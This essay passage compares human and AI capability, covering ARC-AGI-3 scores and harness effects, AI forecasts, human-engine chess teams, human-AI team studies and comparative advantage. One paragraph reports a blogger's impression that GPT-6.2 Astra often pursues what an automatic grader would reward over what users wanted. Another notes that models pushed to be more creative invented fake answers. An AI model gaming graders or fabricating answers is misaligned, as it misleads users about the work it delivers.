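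ARC-AGI-3 tests some of what critics say machines lack, though it doesn't measure creativity in the usual sense. The player has to discover what unfamiliar things are good for and find a goal that nobody has stated. Finding that goal is still easier than choosing one's own, because the game's designer has already chosen it.

People can solve every game in the test. When the test launched, the best AI score was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two later models. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Someone who had looked at the results in spring could easily have mistaken the gap between people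 and AI for a permanent one.

The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. This harness is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

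Memory makes a large difference here. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game after engineers turned on both features. No leading model on the official table had got past the first level. The model itself was the same, so part of its earlier failure came from losing track of its own reasoning.

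A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill behind the first score presumably came from the people who built the harness. Chollet's rule, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is to ban harnesses built for the test and accept general settings available to every customer. This seems right, since people are allowed to remember their earlier reasoning.

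By late November, the table in ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. The entry for GPT-6 nearly matches Astra's result with OpenAI's features, so these scores shouldn't be compared directly with 62.7 percent. Models from many other companies remained far behind. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42 percent in October, so new models don't automatically pass the test.

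ARC Prize's staff had expected that even a machine that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median among the players who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public, so Astra beat typical players but not necessarily the best ones. The count also leaves out everything the model does between moves, and Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $26,000.

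Training on similar puzzles may explain some of the progress. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour codes of the earlier puzzles in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned them, which suggests that its training included many such puzzles. The foundation designed the new test's private games to differ more from the public ones, but it can't rule out that companies trained their models on thousands of games they made themselves.

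The reply that one test isn't general intelligence is especially reasonable here because the foundation made it in advance. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it kept that position after Astra's result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was bolder, suggesting that people may look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival.

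Real life is messier than these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often pursues what an automatic grader would reward. He also reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't rule out this weakness.

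The foundation calls the gap between people and machines "definitionally a moving target" and designs each new test around what machines still can't do, so the latest test will always show people ahead when it comes out. The time machines take to catch up is more informative, and it fell from about five years for ARC-AGI-1 to about six months for ARC-AGI-3. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* also described machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation as still well out of reach. Astra's score doesn't contradict that, and the foundation now wants to find ways to test open-ended innovation.

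### What researchers expect

Researchers disagree widely about when machines will do everything better than people. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10 percent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast date for a 50 percent chance had been 2060.

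The answers depended heavily on how the question was framed. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many of the researchers didn't have a settled forecast. The survey also predates all the results of 2026, so its dates are better evidence of disagreement than of what researchers think now.

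In a similar survey in 2016, researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of writing a bestselling book by 2049. They evidently thought creative writing would take a long time, but the typical forecast wasn't "never". Experts in AI may overrate their own field, as Simon and Newell did. Still, a person who says "never" claims far more certainty than most people who work on the problem do.

### Human partners in chess

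"Always" can mean that people will stay ahead of machines or, more modestly, that people will always have something to add. Prescott's prediction that people with AI would beat AI alone is a version of the more modest claim, and chess was once the best example of it.

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov helped launch a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005, an online tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. The amateurs knew which program to trust in each kind of position, and when to make it look deeper. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers mattered more than the strength of the player or the machine.

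That advantage faded as the programs improved. A human partner helps only by overruling the program when it is wrong, and this gets harder as its mistakes become rarer. Suppose a program chooses a good move in 990 of 1,000 positions. Its partner corrects five of the ten mistakes but also replaces 1 percent of the good moves, about ten, with bad ones, so the program would do better alone. If the program had made 100 mistakes, the same partner would have corrected 50 and spoiled nine good moves.

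Modern chess engines are so strong that even a world champion seldom has grounds to overrule them. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws. A patient expert can still direct an engine's search, but gains little by doing so. Human partners made a real contribution for some years and then mostly stopped. Anyone who says humans will "always" contribute has to show that the same won't happen in other fields.

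### Teams outside chess

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 370 pooled results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did better than people without AI.

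The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached only 69 percent. People who are good at a task seem to know better when to trust the machine, while those who are weaker than the machine overrule it too often, as in the chess example.

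Creative tasks were the exception. Teams' performance fell when they had to make decisions but rose by 0.19 standard deviations when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, because only about a tenth of the results came from them.

The exception may arise because creative work has many parts. A person can supply the idea and let the machine write a draft, whereas in a decision the two usually compete to give one answer. This favours people as long as they are better at some part of the work. But the experiments ended in mid-2023, when the machines were much weaker. If teams gain most where people are the better partner, the gain in creative work should shrink as models improve and could eventually turn into a loss.

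Newer evidence doesn't yet settle this. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people who didn't, but their ideas were much less varied. The study found no reliable difference in creativity between people alone and AI alone. Its main comparison was between people with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether people working with AI are more creative than AI alone.

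*A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, the preprint of Wang and colleagues' study, uses "collaboration" to refer to prompts that told models to answer as a famous genius or as a member of some group, so no teams were involved. When the researchers kept telling models to be more creative, the models began to invent fake answers. This is useful to know about prompting, but it can't show what a skilled person adds.

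Evidence from medicine resembles the hotel reviews. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors apparently didn't take its advice when it disagreed with them. Training might fix that, but it would mean teaching doctors when to defer to GPT-4.

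### Useful without being better

Even if machines surpassed people at every task, people could still have useful work because of comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries. The best division of work depends on how much of one thing each worker has to give up to produce another, not on who is better at producing it.

Suppose that in one hour a machine can design 100 posters or interview 10 customers, and a person can design one poster or interview one customer. The machine is better at both. But each interview costs the machine 10 posters it could have designed, while it costs the person only one. If a company has one hour of machine time and ten people for an hour, and it needs ten interviews, it has two simple choices:

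| Who does the interviews | Interviews | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | 10 | 10 |
| The people | 10 | 100 |

The company gets ten times as many posters if the people do the interviews, even though the machine is better at interviewing too. In this example, the machine does the more creative task, making posters, because that is where its lead is larger.

The argument works only if machine time is scarce. If the company can rent another machine for $5 an hour and it does ten customer interviews in that time, the company has no reason to pay a person more than 50 cents for an interview, however well the person does it. Comparative advantage implies that people can still contribute something, but they may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after trucks became common, but for most owners the work no longer paid for the feed.

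People may also keep better-paid work because customers want a human performer or the law requires a human judge, but none of this would mean that humans are always more creative.
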